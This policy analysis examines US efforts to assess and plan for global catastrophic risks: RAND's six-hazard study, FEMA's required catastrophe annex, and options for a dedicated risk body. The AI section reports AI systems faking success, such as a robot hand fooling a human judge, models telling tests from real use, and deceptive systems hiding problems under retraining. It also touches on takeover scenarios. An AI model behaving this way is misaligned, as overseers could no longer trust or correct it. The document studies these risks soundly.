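Some of the tournament's questions about AI have since been settled. The superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists about 9 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One miss doesn't discredit a method, but both groups gave low odds to something that happened within three years, which is a reason for caution about their forecasts of AI catastrophe up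 to 2100.

Surveys are weaker than tournaments because nobody scores the answers. Willis and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The median was also 5 percent in an identical survey in 2016, but 2 percent in a similar one in 2019. AI changed enormously between 2016 and 2022, so the answers probably weren't following the evidence closely.

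### The UK's National Risk Register

Governments that must compare dozens of hazards often use a matrix, a chart with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. The best-known example is the National Risk Register, which the British government has published since 2008. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of the event, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. In the 2023 edition, the likelihood score covered the next five years for accidents and natural hazards and the next two for deliberate attacks. A pandemic scored 4 for likelihood, meaning a 5 to 25 percent chance, and 5 for impact.

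A risk matrix gives ministers a single page that shows floods, cyberattacks and pandemics together, and makes it easy to ask which department is responsible for each. In *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management*, the American researchers Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues (2024) also suggested risk matrices as a way for state, local, tribal and territorial governments to set priorities among very different hazards.

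The scales distinguish poorly between risks at the extremes, though. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2 percent, so a supereruption, at about 0.03 percent over five years, would share it with the impact of a 3-kilometre asteroid, which is hundreds of times less likely. The highest impact band begins at about 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed 1,100 people would get the same score as COVID-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, or a pandemic that killed half the country. Requiring a worst case to be "reasonable" may also exclude the scenarios that matter most for global catastrophic risk. The 2023 register left AI off the chart and listed it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens society.

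A matrix also treats each hazard separately. *Democratising Risk*, by Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticizes this kind of threat-by-threat model as simplistic and out of step with practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science. The criticism is fair, because a country that could divert an asteroid in normal times might fail to do so after a nuclear war, and neither entry on the chart would show this. But officials can at least finish a list of separate hazards, while the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as hazards are added.

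### How RAND assessed the six hazards

Willis and colleagues searched research databases for unclassified studies of the six hazards. They did not run an expert elicitation or build new models. They wrote a chapter on each hazard, answering the same questions: what could cause the catastrophe, what harm it would do, how good the evidence is, whether the risk will change in the next decade, and what could reduce it.

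They described harm in four categories. Mortality is a rough count of deaths, from millions or fewer to billions. Ecosystem instability covers damage to the natural systems people depend on, and societal instability covers economic loss and failures of government. The fourth category, reduced human capability, comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and includes health, relationships and control over one's surroundings. The team added the last three because a disaster might kill relatively few people and still stop organized society from functioning. They also wanted an approach that people with different ethical views could accept, including those who reject weighing trillions of future lives against the needs of people alive today.

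| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing |
| Asteroids and comets | From once a century (city-sized damage) to once in 10 million years (global) | Geological record and observations of the sky | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Increasing |
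| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; over 4°C less than 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, poor for tipping points | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, poor for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | 6.7 in 100,000 a year | Clear that they occur; global effects uncertain | Constant |

A risk's likelihood may be better understood than its harm, or the other way round. The chance of a supereruption is fairly well known, but the team had low confidence in its estimate that the resulting colder climate would kill hundreds of millions to billions of people. A toll of 200 million would mean an expected loss of about 13,000 deaths a year, and a toll of 2 billion would mean about 130,000. Physicists know very well what a nuclear warhead does to a city, but nobody knows how likely a nuclear war is.

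The team concluded that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. They attributed changes in risk to technology, weak international governance, stalled human development and the way hazards make one another worse. The finding is plausible but less solid than the table suggests. The table lists the risk from AI as increasing, but the team wrote that the uncertainty is too great to determine the change with any confidence. They expected more frequent and larger pandemic threats but thought better vaccines and detection might offset them. That leaves climate change and nuclear war as support for the finding, and the team didn't regard the most likely amount of warming as a global catastrophe.

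The case that the risk is rising is strongest for nuclear war. Global stockpiles were growing again after decades of reductions, China was expanding its arsenal, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons was due to lapse. The treaty expired on schedule in February 2026.

### Probabilities the law asked for

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. The first was a lack of evidence. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and long past, and scientists poorly understand the processes that could lead to extreme climate change. They thought structured elicitation would probably "fall short" for very new or poorly understood risks, and they would have low confidence in numbers from any source. The second reason was that people use probabilities to compare risks, and these six arise in such different ways that a comparison would "submerge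 more information than it would reveal". They preferred to describe how each catastrophe might unfold, so that officials could see where to intervene and test their plans against many possible futures.

The U.S. Code requires expert estimates of "cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk in the next 30 years", with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. Congress asked for estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but attached no such condition to the cumulative estimate. Willis and colleagues included the individual estimates, with that condition, in their list of the tasks they had taken on, but left out the cumulative one.

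A simple calculation shows why they might have done so. If the hazards are independent, the cumulative risk is 1 minus the product of the chances that each one doesn't happen. A supereruption contributes about 0.2 percent over 30 years, and a 3-kilometre asteroid about 0.0003 percent. Everything then depends on the choice of estimate for nuclear war:

| Source for nuclear war | Chance over about 30 years | Combined with the two natural hazards |
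|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2050 | 0.83% | 1.0% |
| Hellman, 0.3% a year | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Hellman, 1% a year | 26% | 26% |
| Hellman, 3% a year | 60% | 60% |

The total ranges from 1 to 60 percent, excluding AI, pandemics and climate change. Most of it comes from one hazard with some of the weakest evidence, and the hazards with the best evidence add very little.

The published estimates are also for different events, which partly explains why they range from "negligible" to over 80 percent. Hellman's is for a large-scale nuclear war, the tournament's is for a catastrophe, and others are for human extinction. The highest figure in the nuclear chapter's table is Hellman's 54 percent by 2100, though an annual risk of 3 percent would give about 90 percent. The table also seems to misstate Toby Ord's estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, listing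 it as 0.01 percent when *The Precipice* gives 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent.

RAND's argument justifies refusing to give a single number, but not omitting a cumulative estimate altogether. The team could have published a range, shown which hazards and sources produced it, and attached the confidence ratings it already used elsewhere. Officials who divide a budget among six hazards have to make assumptions about likelihood, and they will make them less carefully if nobody writes them down. As the earlier cost-benefit examples showed, even a very rough probability can be enough to decide whether a cheap measure is worthwhile.

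The team still couldn't avoid judging likelihood, because saying that risk is rising is itself a judgment of likelihood. The AI chapter rates the chance of AI causing a global environmental catastrophe as about equal to the chance of humans causing one, "which seems high as it is". That rating isn't a number, so readers can't compare it with a figure like 6.7 in 100,000.

The terminology is also a problem. Risk analysts usually distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is chance variation that more study can't remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can shrink with research. Willis and colleagues nearly reverse this, describing aleatory uncertainty as knowable in principle and epistemic uncertainty as "not knowable". The mistake doesn't change their findings, but it could confuse an official deciding which uncertainties are worth paying to reduce.

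### The recommendations, and what Congress received

Willis and colleagues made five recommendations to the United States and other countries:

- Use comprehensive risk assessments in managing these risks.
- Fund a larger, coordinated research programme to reduce uncertainty and find better ways of managing the risks.
- Develop plans and strategies where assessments have adequate evidence behind them.
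- Expand international dialogue and cooperation.
- Adapt planning to uncertainties that research can't resolve.

The third recommendation is the most likely to cause trouble, because an agency short of money could reasonably read it as permission to delay work on engineered pathogens and AI. The team sorted hazards by the geographic extent of the damage and the quality of the evidence, and thought FEMA and DHS could begin organizing useful responses to regional, well-understood ones, such as small asteroids and stronger hurricanes. These are also the hazards least likely to set back civilization. The fifth recommendation is meant to prevent such delay by favouring strategies that work tolerably well across many scenarios over those that are ideal for one. But it is much vaguer, and the team acknowledged that risks outside the regional, well-understood group would need new methods and stronger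 institutions.

RAND announced the study in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on October 31, 2024. It is unclear whether DHS ever formally sent Congress the report that the law requires, which may not be the same document as RAND's study. RAND did the study as a contractor, and it carries a notice that its results don't necessarily reflect official DHS opinion. The team described it as useful for "informing FEMA's response" to the Act. The Secretary of Homeland Security is legally responsible for the report and could have added a cover letter, a cumulative estimate or legislative recommendations. If the Secretary sent the four committees only RAND's study, Congress did not get everything it had asked for.

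### The dispute over climate change

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. welcomed the RAND assessment and paid most attention to its climate chapter. He stressed that it did not call climate change an existential risk and that it found most of the danger to be local and regional. He quoted its observation that no published study had suggested a single event in which climate change killed a quarter of the world's population, about 2 billion people. Even the deaths over a whole century would not reach that level. He thought concern about climate was overshadowing dangers that receive less attention, as pandemics did before COVID-19.

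Pielke read the assessment correctly on extinction. His stronger claim, that it clearly rejected climate change as a catastrophic health risk, depends on the threshold for catastrophe. A quarter of humanity is 200 times the 10 million deaths that some scholars use to define a global catastrophe, and Willis and colleagues said that deaths alone were not enough to define one. They also wrote that warming above 4°C could have catastrophic outcomes, although they put its probability below 1 percent. A probability that low is no reason to exclude a hazard, since nobody proposes dropping supereruptions from the list, and the chance of one in 30 years is only about 0.2 percent.

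The absence of studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers have concentrated on warming of 1.5°C and 2°C, the limits in the Paris Agreement, and have done little work on how a failed harvest might lead to migration or war. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, has noted that there are few quantitative estimates of the total worldwide effects of warming of 3°C or more.

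No one seems to have published a detailed reply to Pielke, and the assessment attracted little public argument. Pielke also contrasted it with the National Climate Assessment, which he said the White House and activist groups had heavily influenced, and he attributed the difference to RAND's independence. RAND is independent, but it was working for DHS on a list of hazards that Congress had written.

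### How the AI chapter has aged

Willis and colleagues wrote the AI chapter when the leading examples of AI were chatbots such as GPT-4. They described existing systems as "narrow", meaning that each produced output for a single kind of task, and illustrated AI's failures with a lawyer who had cited court cases that ChatGPT made up. They thought AI's main danger was that it would make other catastrophes worse. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI systems could take control from humans within 30 years, and called such scenarios "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

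Even in 2024, the evidence was weak for such a strong conclusion. The same chapter says that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain and that little data or rigorous modelling exists. A lack of evidence for a danger counts against it only if researchers have searched hard enough that they would probably have found some, and by the team's own account the search had hardly begun.

In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report described systems that could carry out software tasks on their own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, which had the backing of more than 30 countries and international organizations. It said that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety test results harder to trust. It also said that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not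 rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These findings don't show that a takeover is likely, but developers and government scientists were now measuring behaviour involved in scenarios that RAND had left to philosophers.

The policy part of the chapter became outdated even sooner. The team presented President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to share safety test results with the government, as a step toward managing the risk. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than three months after RAND announced the assessment.

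Other parts of the chapter have held up well, including its account of how AI fails. The team explained that an AI system trained to reach a measurable goal may learn to fake success, as when a robot hand hovered between a ball and the camera so that the human judge thought it had grasped the ball. They warned that retraining a deceptive system could hide the problem rather than fix it. They also pointed out that someone who learns how to make a toxic molecule still has to synthesize it, which remains a real obstacle. But the chapter's account of what AI can do and how soon it might matter is out of date, and an official would need that part to set priorities.

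On the current schedule, DHS doesn't have to replace the chapter until December 2033. Pielke recommended updating the whole assessment every year or two, but supereruptions and large asteroids don't need such frequent review. A better arrangement would give each hazard its own timetable, with yearly reviews for AI and engineered pathogens. It would also include a new chapter whenever something important changes, such as when an arms treaty ends.

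However, DHS would need people to do the work. RAND's study had nineteen authors, and FEMA has struggled to assess much more familiar dangers. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined FEMA's National Risk Index, which compares communities' exposure to natural hazards. GAO reported in *Disaster Risk* (2026) that FEMA had only partially followed leading practices for risk assessment and information quality when it developed and maintained the index.

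## Plans and exercises for meeting basic needs after a catastrophe

Besides the assessment, the 2022 Act requires a plan for keeping people alive after a catastrophe. DHS must add this plan, the catastrophic incident annex, to each of the federal government's interagency operational plans, which describe how departments work together on disasters. FEMA must then test it in a national exercise. Almost four years after the Act became law, there appears to be no public record of the annex, the exercise or the reports to Congress that should follow.

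### What the annex must contain and assume

*Title 6—Domestic Security* describes the annex as a strategy for the "health, safety, and general welfare" of civilians. The annex must explain how the government would meet basic needs, including food, water, shelter, communications, health care and public safety. It must also cover cooperation with states, tribes, companies and charities, relief from allied countries, and the legal powers agencies would use. DHS must also promote "non-reliance on government relief" through alerts when danger is rising, larger domestic supplies of essential goods, and campaigns that explain what help to expect.

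The Act also sets the conditions that planners must assume, which are much worse than those in FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), the general plan for federal disaster response.

| | FEMA's general plan | The annex |
|---|---|---|
| State and local governments | Run out of capacity and ask for help | Are badly hit themselves or largely unable to function |
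| Armed forces | Help with the response | Can't add much, because of a conflict or the catastrophe itself |
| Infrastructure | Damage spreads between systems, which recover at different times | Several kinds are offline or destroyed, possibly including power, transport, communications, health care and water |
| Federal government | Keeps essential functions running, if possible with almost no interruption | No assumption of damage |

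When Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck less than two weeks apart in 2024, FEMA deployed a record 13,500 employees and brought in recovery staff from other regions, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026). Under the annex's assumptions, those regions may need their staff at home. An earlier *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008) covered cases where state and local authorities couldn't set up a command structure at first. Under that annex, FEMA would coordinate only until those authorities recovered, whereas the 2022 Act doesn't tell planners to expect a recovery.

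However, the assumptions don't include damage to the federal government, even though FEMA's general plan depends on federal agencies continuing to work. The Act's sponsors had also dropped their proposed review of continuity plans. The assumptions describe broken infrastructure, which fits a war or a cyberattack better than a supereruption, after which the power might stay on while harvests failed. Food and agriculture aren't among the five sectors that the Act says might be disrupted.

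The Act also requires DHS to coordinate with state governments and to assume that they barely function. Planners could meet both requirements by preparing for some states to be able to act and others not.

### Planning for three months without power

Suppose a cyberattack cuts off electricity to 50 million people for three months. Planners could build on FEMA's existing incident annex for power outages, but the 2022 Act requires them to assume that much else has failed too.

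Water would be the most urgent problem. Emergency planners usually allow a gallon per person per day. For 50 million people, that is 10,000 loads a day for tankers carrying 5,000 gallons each, while most filling stations couldn't pump fuel. Deliveries on that scale for three months are hardly realistic, so planners have to keep water and sewage plants running on generators and decide how to divide diesel between those plants and hospitals. Utilities might also have to operate without remote controls. According to CalMutuals (2026), utilities in the Environmental Protection Agency's 2026 drill practise working with little or no telephone or internet service.

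Food is easier to move. Two thousand calories of dry rice weigh a little over half a kilogram, so 50 million people would need about 28,000 tonnes a day, or 1,400 loads for 20-tonne trucks. Private distributors move more than that in normal times. FEMA has roughly 21,000 employees, one for every 2,400 people in the blackout, so it could not distribute the food alone. Planners therefore have to decide whether the government would hand out food itself or give private distributors fuel and protection, and how shops would sell food without card payments. They also need a rule for rationing. The 2008 annex let the federal government cut supplies to one place when several were competing for them, but officials would still have to choose which place.

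Household supplies would help mostly by delaying the need for aid. FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* (2024) cites a 2023 survey in which 51 percent of adults believed they were prepared for a disaster, up from 42 percent in 2017, though probably few of them were thinking of a three-month blackout. If half the people affected had food for two weeks, the amount to deliver over 90 days would fall by only about 8 percent, but relief workers would have two weeks to organize before those people needed deliveries.

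Backup power at mobile phone towers typically lasts for hours or days, so the plan has to specify another way to reach people, most likely battery and car radios, and which transmitters get fuel. A long blackout would test all four areas that FEMA's preparedness report identified as continuing difficulties: public information, mass care (shelter, food and similar help), infrastructure and cybersecurity.

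Public order raises the hardest legal questions. Local police may not be functioning. The Act lists the state National Guards among DHS's partners but directs planners to assume that the US military can't help much, so the plan has to specify whether Guard units are available and who commands them if nobody can reach the governor. Federal law generally bars federal troops from police work, but the president can invoke exceptions.

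Someone also has to start the federal response if governors can't ask for it. The president or the Secretary of Homeland Security can tell FEMA to coordinate a response outside the Stafford Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*. But former FEMA deputy administrator Erik Hooks warns in HSToday's *Bridging the Cyber-Physical Divide* that existing playbooks and legal powers don't fully fit cascading failures caused by cyberattacks.

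### Which steps DHS has completed

The annex has no deadline, and the due dates for the exercise and the after-action report to Congress depend on when DHS adds it. If DHS added the annex on January 1, 2027, the exercise would be due by January 2028. The report, which describes what went well and badly in the exercise, would be due by January 2029, six years after the Act became law. DHS may include its recommendations to Congress in the same report.

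FEMA's 2023 plan names five incident annexes, for food and agriculture, biological incidents, power outages, nuclear and radiological incidents, and oil and chemical spills. None is the annex the Act requires. This is weak evidence that the annex doesn't exist, because FEMA issued the plan only three months after the Act and can classify annexes, so DHS may have written it later or kept it from the public. FEMA reviews the plan every four years, so 2027 is an obvious time to add the annex if it doesn't yet exist.

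There is also no public sign that FEMA has held the required exercise. The agency runs a large national exercise every two years, and the 2024 one simulated a hurricane in Hawaii and cyberattacks in Guam. The latest began in April 2026 and continues into 2027. Its scenario, terrorist cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, is much closer to the conditions in the Act. But the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) does not connect it with the annex. The State of Colorado is also taking part, so the exercise doesn't seem to assume that every state government has stopped working.

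The subject of these exercises often follows the priorities of senior officials on the National Security Council. FEMA doesn't choose it directly, and doesn't publish the results. GAO found in 2020 that FEMA lacked a formal way to track lessons and corrections, and DHS has since introduced a system for doing so. The 2022 Act doesn't require anyone to publish the after-action report or the recommendations, so FEMA could complete the exercise without leaving much of a public record. No public copy of the recommendations appears to exist.

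Progress on such plans has been slow before. Congress told FEMA in 2006 to revise the earlier catastrophic annex, and in 2013 legislators were still asking GAO about the status of that work. Any committee that oversees DHS could ask the same question about the 2022 annex.

### Staff losses and the reorganization of FEMA

FEMA has most of the staff needed for this work, but it was under threat for much of 2025, when President Trump called for eliminating it in its existing form. More than 4,300 people left the agency in the 2025 fiscal year, 55 percent more than the year before, and about 21,000 remained by April 2026. GAO found that FEMA had withdrawn its strategic plan and made cuts without analysing how many people it needed. The DHS reserve of volunteers from other offices and agencies also shrank, from 600 available people in 2025 to 240 for the 2026 hurricane season, according to ASIS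 International, a security professionals' association.

A few people can write a catastrophe plan, but they have to know how the departments work, so the loss of experienced staff probably matters more than the total number lost. Nearly half of FEMA's 38 top posts were vacant, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Fired FEMA Nominee Returns to Lead Disaster Agency*. Cameron Hamilton has since filled an important one, becoming the first permanent administrator of Trump's second term, according to Frank (2026) in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*. Congress can now hold a Senate-confirmed official responsible for the annex and its exercise.

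In late 2025, senior DHS officials told FEMA to plan for a deeper staff cut of 50 percent. The resulting plan would have left 11,383 employees, although FEMA's own offices recommended 23,000, according to NOTUS's *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says*. The administration never carried out the plan, and in September 2026 a federal judge ruled it unlawful. Santana's *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026) reports that the judge relied on rules from after Hurricane Katrina that leave staffing decisions to FEMA and stop DHS from substantially reducing the agency's functions. Those rules partly protect FEMA's planning capacity from DHS, but they can't stop experienced people from resigning.

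The effect on funding for catastrophe planning is harder to trace. IBTimes UK reported that FEMA had cancelled billions of dollars for disaster mitigation, which limits damage from future disasters, but there seems to be no public figure for spending on the annex. A 2006 provision in *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires FEMA to give Congress a yearly estimate of the resources needed for and devoted to catastrophic response, including planning, exercises and surge staff. The cost of the annex would belong in that estimate.

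The FEMA Review Council, which Trump set up in January 2025, approved its final report on May 7, 2026. The council recommends that states lead disaster response with federal support, and it includes standards for catastrophic planning and exercises in that recommendation, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026). It also proposes raising the damage threshold for federal rebuilding aid by more than 50 percent. About 29 percent of past disasters would not have qualified under the higher threshold, according to *FEMA Reform Proposal Signals Major Shift in Disaster Policy*, from the American Society of Civil Engineers' Infrastructure Report Card.

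This could help catastrophe planning. FEMA had 1,079 open disaster declarations in June 2026, and having fewer small ones would free staff for other work if the agency kept those staff. States with their own reserves would also depend less on the federal government. But the annex is for a situation in which states can't lead, and poorer states may not build much capacity of their own. The council would at least keep federal search-and-rescue teams, disaster medical teams and the public alert system, all of which the annex would need.

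Hamilton seems to favour the same approach. In a recording that POLITICO obtained, he tells state emergency managers to plan to handle most disasters without federal help, according to a critical newsletter, *They Just Cancelled Your Disaster Insurance. Nobody Sent You the Letter* (Hopkins, 2026).

Most of the council's proposals need legislation. The bill most likely to enact them is H.R. 4669, the FEMA Act. A House committee approved it by 57 votes to 3 in September 2025, according to NAMIC, an insurance trade group that supports it. *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the full House had not voted on it by mid-July 2026, and in mid-May the Congressional Research Service knew of no Senate companion bill. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before January 2027. Planners may be reluctant to write a detailed plan while FEMA's place in DHS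 remains unsettled, although their legal duty hasn't changed.

### Response and prevention

The main objection to building the Act around response is that even an excellent annex would not make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic less likely. The Act's defenders can reply that one plan covers many hazards, because survivors need water, food and information whatever caused the disaster. FEMA's basic duties already follow this logic, since the 2006 reform law requires the agency to build common capabilities for all disasters, along with special ones for the incidents that pose the greatest risk.

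The case for a response plan depends on how many deaths it could prevent. Suppose there are five hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing 10 million Americans. The expected loss is 50,000 deaths a year. A plan that prevented 5 percent of the deaths from every hazard would save 2,500 expected lives a year, while halving the probability of one hazard would save 5,000. The plan would have to prevent 10 percent of deaths to match that. A plan that prevented 5 percent might still be the better purchase if it cost much less, or if nobody knew how to halve any of the probabilities, as with supereruptions.

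Response planning can't help if an event leaves no survivors, and it helps less when the main cause of death isn't unmet basic needs. Delivering supplies to homes during a pandemic would let people avoid infection, but it would not replace a vaccine. A general plan for infrastructure failure would be useful even if an AI system caused the failure, although the RAND team saw no role for response planning in AI risk.

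Giving FEMA a response duty also makes sense because it has no power over nuclear weapons or laboratories. The objection is better aimed at Congress, which gave no matching duty to the departments that have that power. Even FEMA's work to reduce damage from ordinary disasters in advance has an uncertain future, since the Review Council's report doesn't discuss funding for it.

The case for shared response capacity also depends on that capacity existing. In November 2024, after hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 4 percent of FEMA's disaster field workforce was available to deploy. Two hurricanes in one part of the country had occupied nearly all of it, so FEMA would need far more people, or much more help from companies and states, to meet basic needs in a national catastrophe.

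## What form a dedicated risk body could take

The 2022 Act gave its duties to DHS and FEMA after its sponsors dropped the interagency committee they had first proposed. Congress could instead have set up a temporary commission, a White House office, a chief risk officer or an independent agency, and it has used some of these designs for single hazards. The table shows the usual form of each, though the law that creates a body can change any detail.

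| Design | Powers | Budget | Independence | Lifespan | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency committee | Shares information and agrees plans; each department keeps its own powers | Usually none; departments lend staff | Low, since members answer to their departments | Until the president or Congress ends it | Senior officials send deputies who can't make decisions |
| Congressional commission | Holds hearings, studies and recommends | From a few hundred thousand dollars to over $10 million in total | High while it lasts | Months to a few years | It closes and Congress ignores its report |
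| White House office | Advises the president and coordinates departments | A few million dollars a year if small | Low, since the president picks its head | Permanent in law | A new president leaves it empty |
| Chief risk officer | Checks other officials' work and warns leaders | One official and a small staff | Depends on access and protection from dismissal | As long as leaders or the law support the post | Leaders stop listening |
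| Independent agency | Anything from investigating to licensing | Often over $100 million a year | Highest on paper, with fixed terms for its leaders | Permanent | It becomes too close to an industry, or the president removes its leaders |

### Interagency committees

A committee is cheap and quick to set up because its members can use their departments' existing powers. But they also represent their departments' interests, and the chair usually can't overrule them.

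Mayer and Carafano (2007), in *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process*, described how this hampered disaster planning after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A committee of the White House's Homeland Security Council brought all the departments together, but the officials who came were not the most senior and often couldn't commit their departments to anything. One participant called the meetings "one step forward, two steps back". Many of the senior officials at preparatory exercises changed each time, so the regular attendees lost time while newcomers caught up. Few departments outside the Pentagon had enough trained planners to take part properly.

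The council also ran cabinet-level exercises that competed with those of DHS. One scenario combined two nuclear explosions, a Category 5 hurricane and a magnitude 8 earthquake, and a senior official nicknamed the series the "Book of Revelations". Mayer and Carafano thought the lessons were either obvious or unaffordable, such as a need for 20,000 extra hospital beds for burn victims. Mayer had worked at DHS, which eventually took over the exercises, so the account is not neutral. But a committee on global catastrophic risk would have the same problem with every exercise, since all the events it studied would be on this scale. Its members would learn more from scenarios that required a decision, such as which hospitals get the remaining diesel.

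A small permanent staff and a fixed meeting schedule would help a committee keep working if its members lost interest. The original 2022 bill provided neither.

### Temporary commissions and electromagnetic pulse

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines a congressional commission as a temporary advisory or commemorative body that is created by Congress, reports to Congress, and has at least some members appointed by members of Congress. The paper counts 174 such commissions since 1989, including a few that organized anniversaries.

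Some of the benefits it lists apply well to catastrophic risk. A commission can take up a subject that no single congressional committee covers, bring in outside specialists, and work on one problem full time. Members from both parties can make its findings more credible. A commission can also draw attention to a subject the public would otherwise ignore, especially if its members are well known.

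Critics reply that commissions let legislators take credit for dealing with a problem without taking a position on it. Commissioners usually don't face voters, and they can meet in private. Congress normally doesn't have to respond to their recommendations. The 9/11 Commission had 80 full-time paid employees, and a separate survey by the Congressional Research Service put the highest spending at over $13 million. Most commissioners are only reimbursed for expenses. Paid commissioners most often get the daily equivalent of $197,200 a year, or about $760, so twelve commissioners working 30 days each would cost about $270,000. Staff and consultants often cost much more.

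Congress has occasionally given commissions more power. In five rounds between 1988 and 2005, a commission drew up a list of military bases to close or reorganize. Once the president had approved the list and sent it to Congress, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it within a set period. Closing a base saves money but hurts its district, so members wanted to avoid blame, and under this procedure none had to vote to close a particular base. The procedure would be less useful for catastrophic risk, because measures such as pandemic prevention hurt no particular district and need money that Congress would still have to appropriate.

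The closest precedent for a commission on an unlikely catastrophe is the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States from Electromagnetic Pulse Attack. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere would produce such a pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. Congress created the commission in 2000 through the annual defense authorization law, the same route the 2022 Act later took. In its main reports, published in 2004 and 2008, the commission urged the government and utilities to protect the power grid. Congress revived it more than once before it closed in 2017.

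In March 2019, fifteen years after the first report, President Trump ordered agencies to coordinate their work on the threat. The same year, the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, published a study in which it predicted regional blackouts but no nationwide collapse of the grid. The commission had been much more pessimistic, but it no longer existed to answer the study or revise its own conclusions. It left a detailed public record that advocates could use, but no one had a continuing duty to follow it up.

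A commission would suit supereruptions better than engineered pathogens, because a single good report on eruptions could stay useful for decades, while Congress might still be holding hearings on a pathogen report when it needed revising.

### The White House pandemic office

On December 29, 2022, six days after the 2022 Act became law, President Biden signed another law creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Unlike the abandoned committee, the office had its own staff and a permanent place in the White House. Under the U.S. Code's section on the *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, its director is the president's principal adviser on pandemics and sits on the National Security Council. The director gives "strategic direction" to the heads of departments, leads a working group that includes health, defense and budget officials, and must report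 to Congress every two years.

The same section left the office easy to abandon. It lets the director hire "not more than 25" people but sets no minimum. It authorizes other departments to give the director information but doesn't require them to. The president appoints the director without Senate confirmation, which makes the post quicker to fill but gives senators no confirmation hearing at which to ask about the office.

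The Biden administration launched the White House pandemic preparedness office in 2023 to take over from the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams, with Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general, as its first director, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*. It had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, and all the Biden staff left after the change of administration. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert and the Trump administration's choice to lead the office, resigned in July 2025, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*. Think Global Health wrote that the office had been without a director since the inauguration, so Parker may never have formally held the title.

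The office then stood empty for about a year, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. In early July 2026, the administration put Sara Brenner, a health official on loan from the Department of Health and Human Services, in charge of it, with no other staff. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". On November 30, the administration made Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). By early December, the administration did not appear to have publicly announced a successor at the pandemic office.

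The law's deadlines continued while the office was empty. Its second report to Congress was due on June 29, 2026, days before Brenner arrived.

The White House says the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council handle pandemic preparedness together. This is reasonable in principle, since presidents need advisers they trust and a familiar council can coordinate as well as a new office, but the evidence so far is less favorable. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules on research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of 90 to 180 days. About a year later the rules still weren't out, and a former official blamed turnover among the White House staff responsible. Most of the criticism in the NOTUS article comes from former officials, some of whom had worked for the office, but the missed deadlines are evidence independent of their opinions.

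Saving money doesn't explain the neglect. An office of 25 employees, at $250,000 each, would cost $6.25 million a year. If a pandemic like COVID-19 happens once a century, the expected loss is $160 billion a year, so the office would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.004 percent.

Congress could require a minimum number of staff, a Senate-confirmed director and a public explanation of any long vacancy. These changes would make it more embarrassing to leave the office empty, but Congress can't make a president listen to an adviser. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump in September to restore the White House's capacity to deal with biological threats, a decision that is still mostly the president's.

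### Chief risk officers and independent agencies

Banks and insurers often have a chief risk officer, who checks the risks that other managers take and doesn't run any part of the business. The officer usually reports to the chief executive but also has direct access to the board, so an executive can't easily suppress an unwelcome warning. A government's risk officer would need a similar right to report to the legislature. In the United States, the post would give Congress one person to question. Reformers in Britain have proposed such a post for their own government.

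A chief risk officer is effective only while leaders want to hear bad news. Lehman Brothers moved its own, Madelyn Antoncic, to another job in 2007, a year before the bank collapsed. A government risk officer would need a fixed term to protect against similar removal and a legal right to other departments' data, but the director of the pandemic office has neither.

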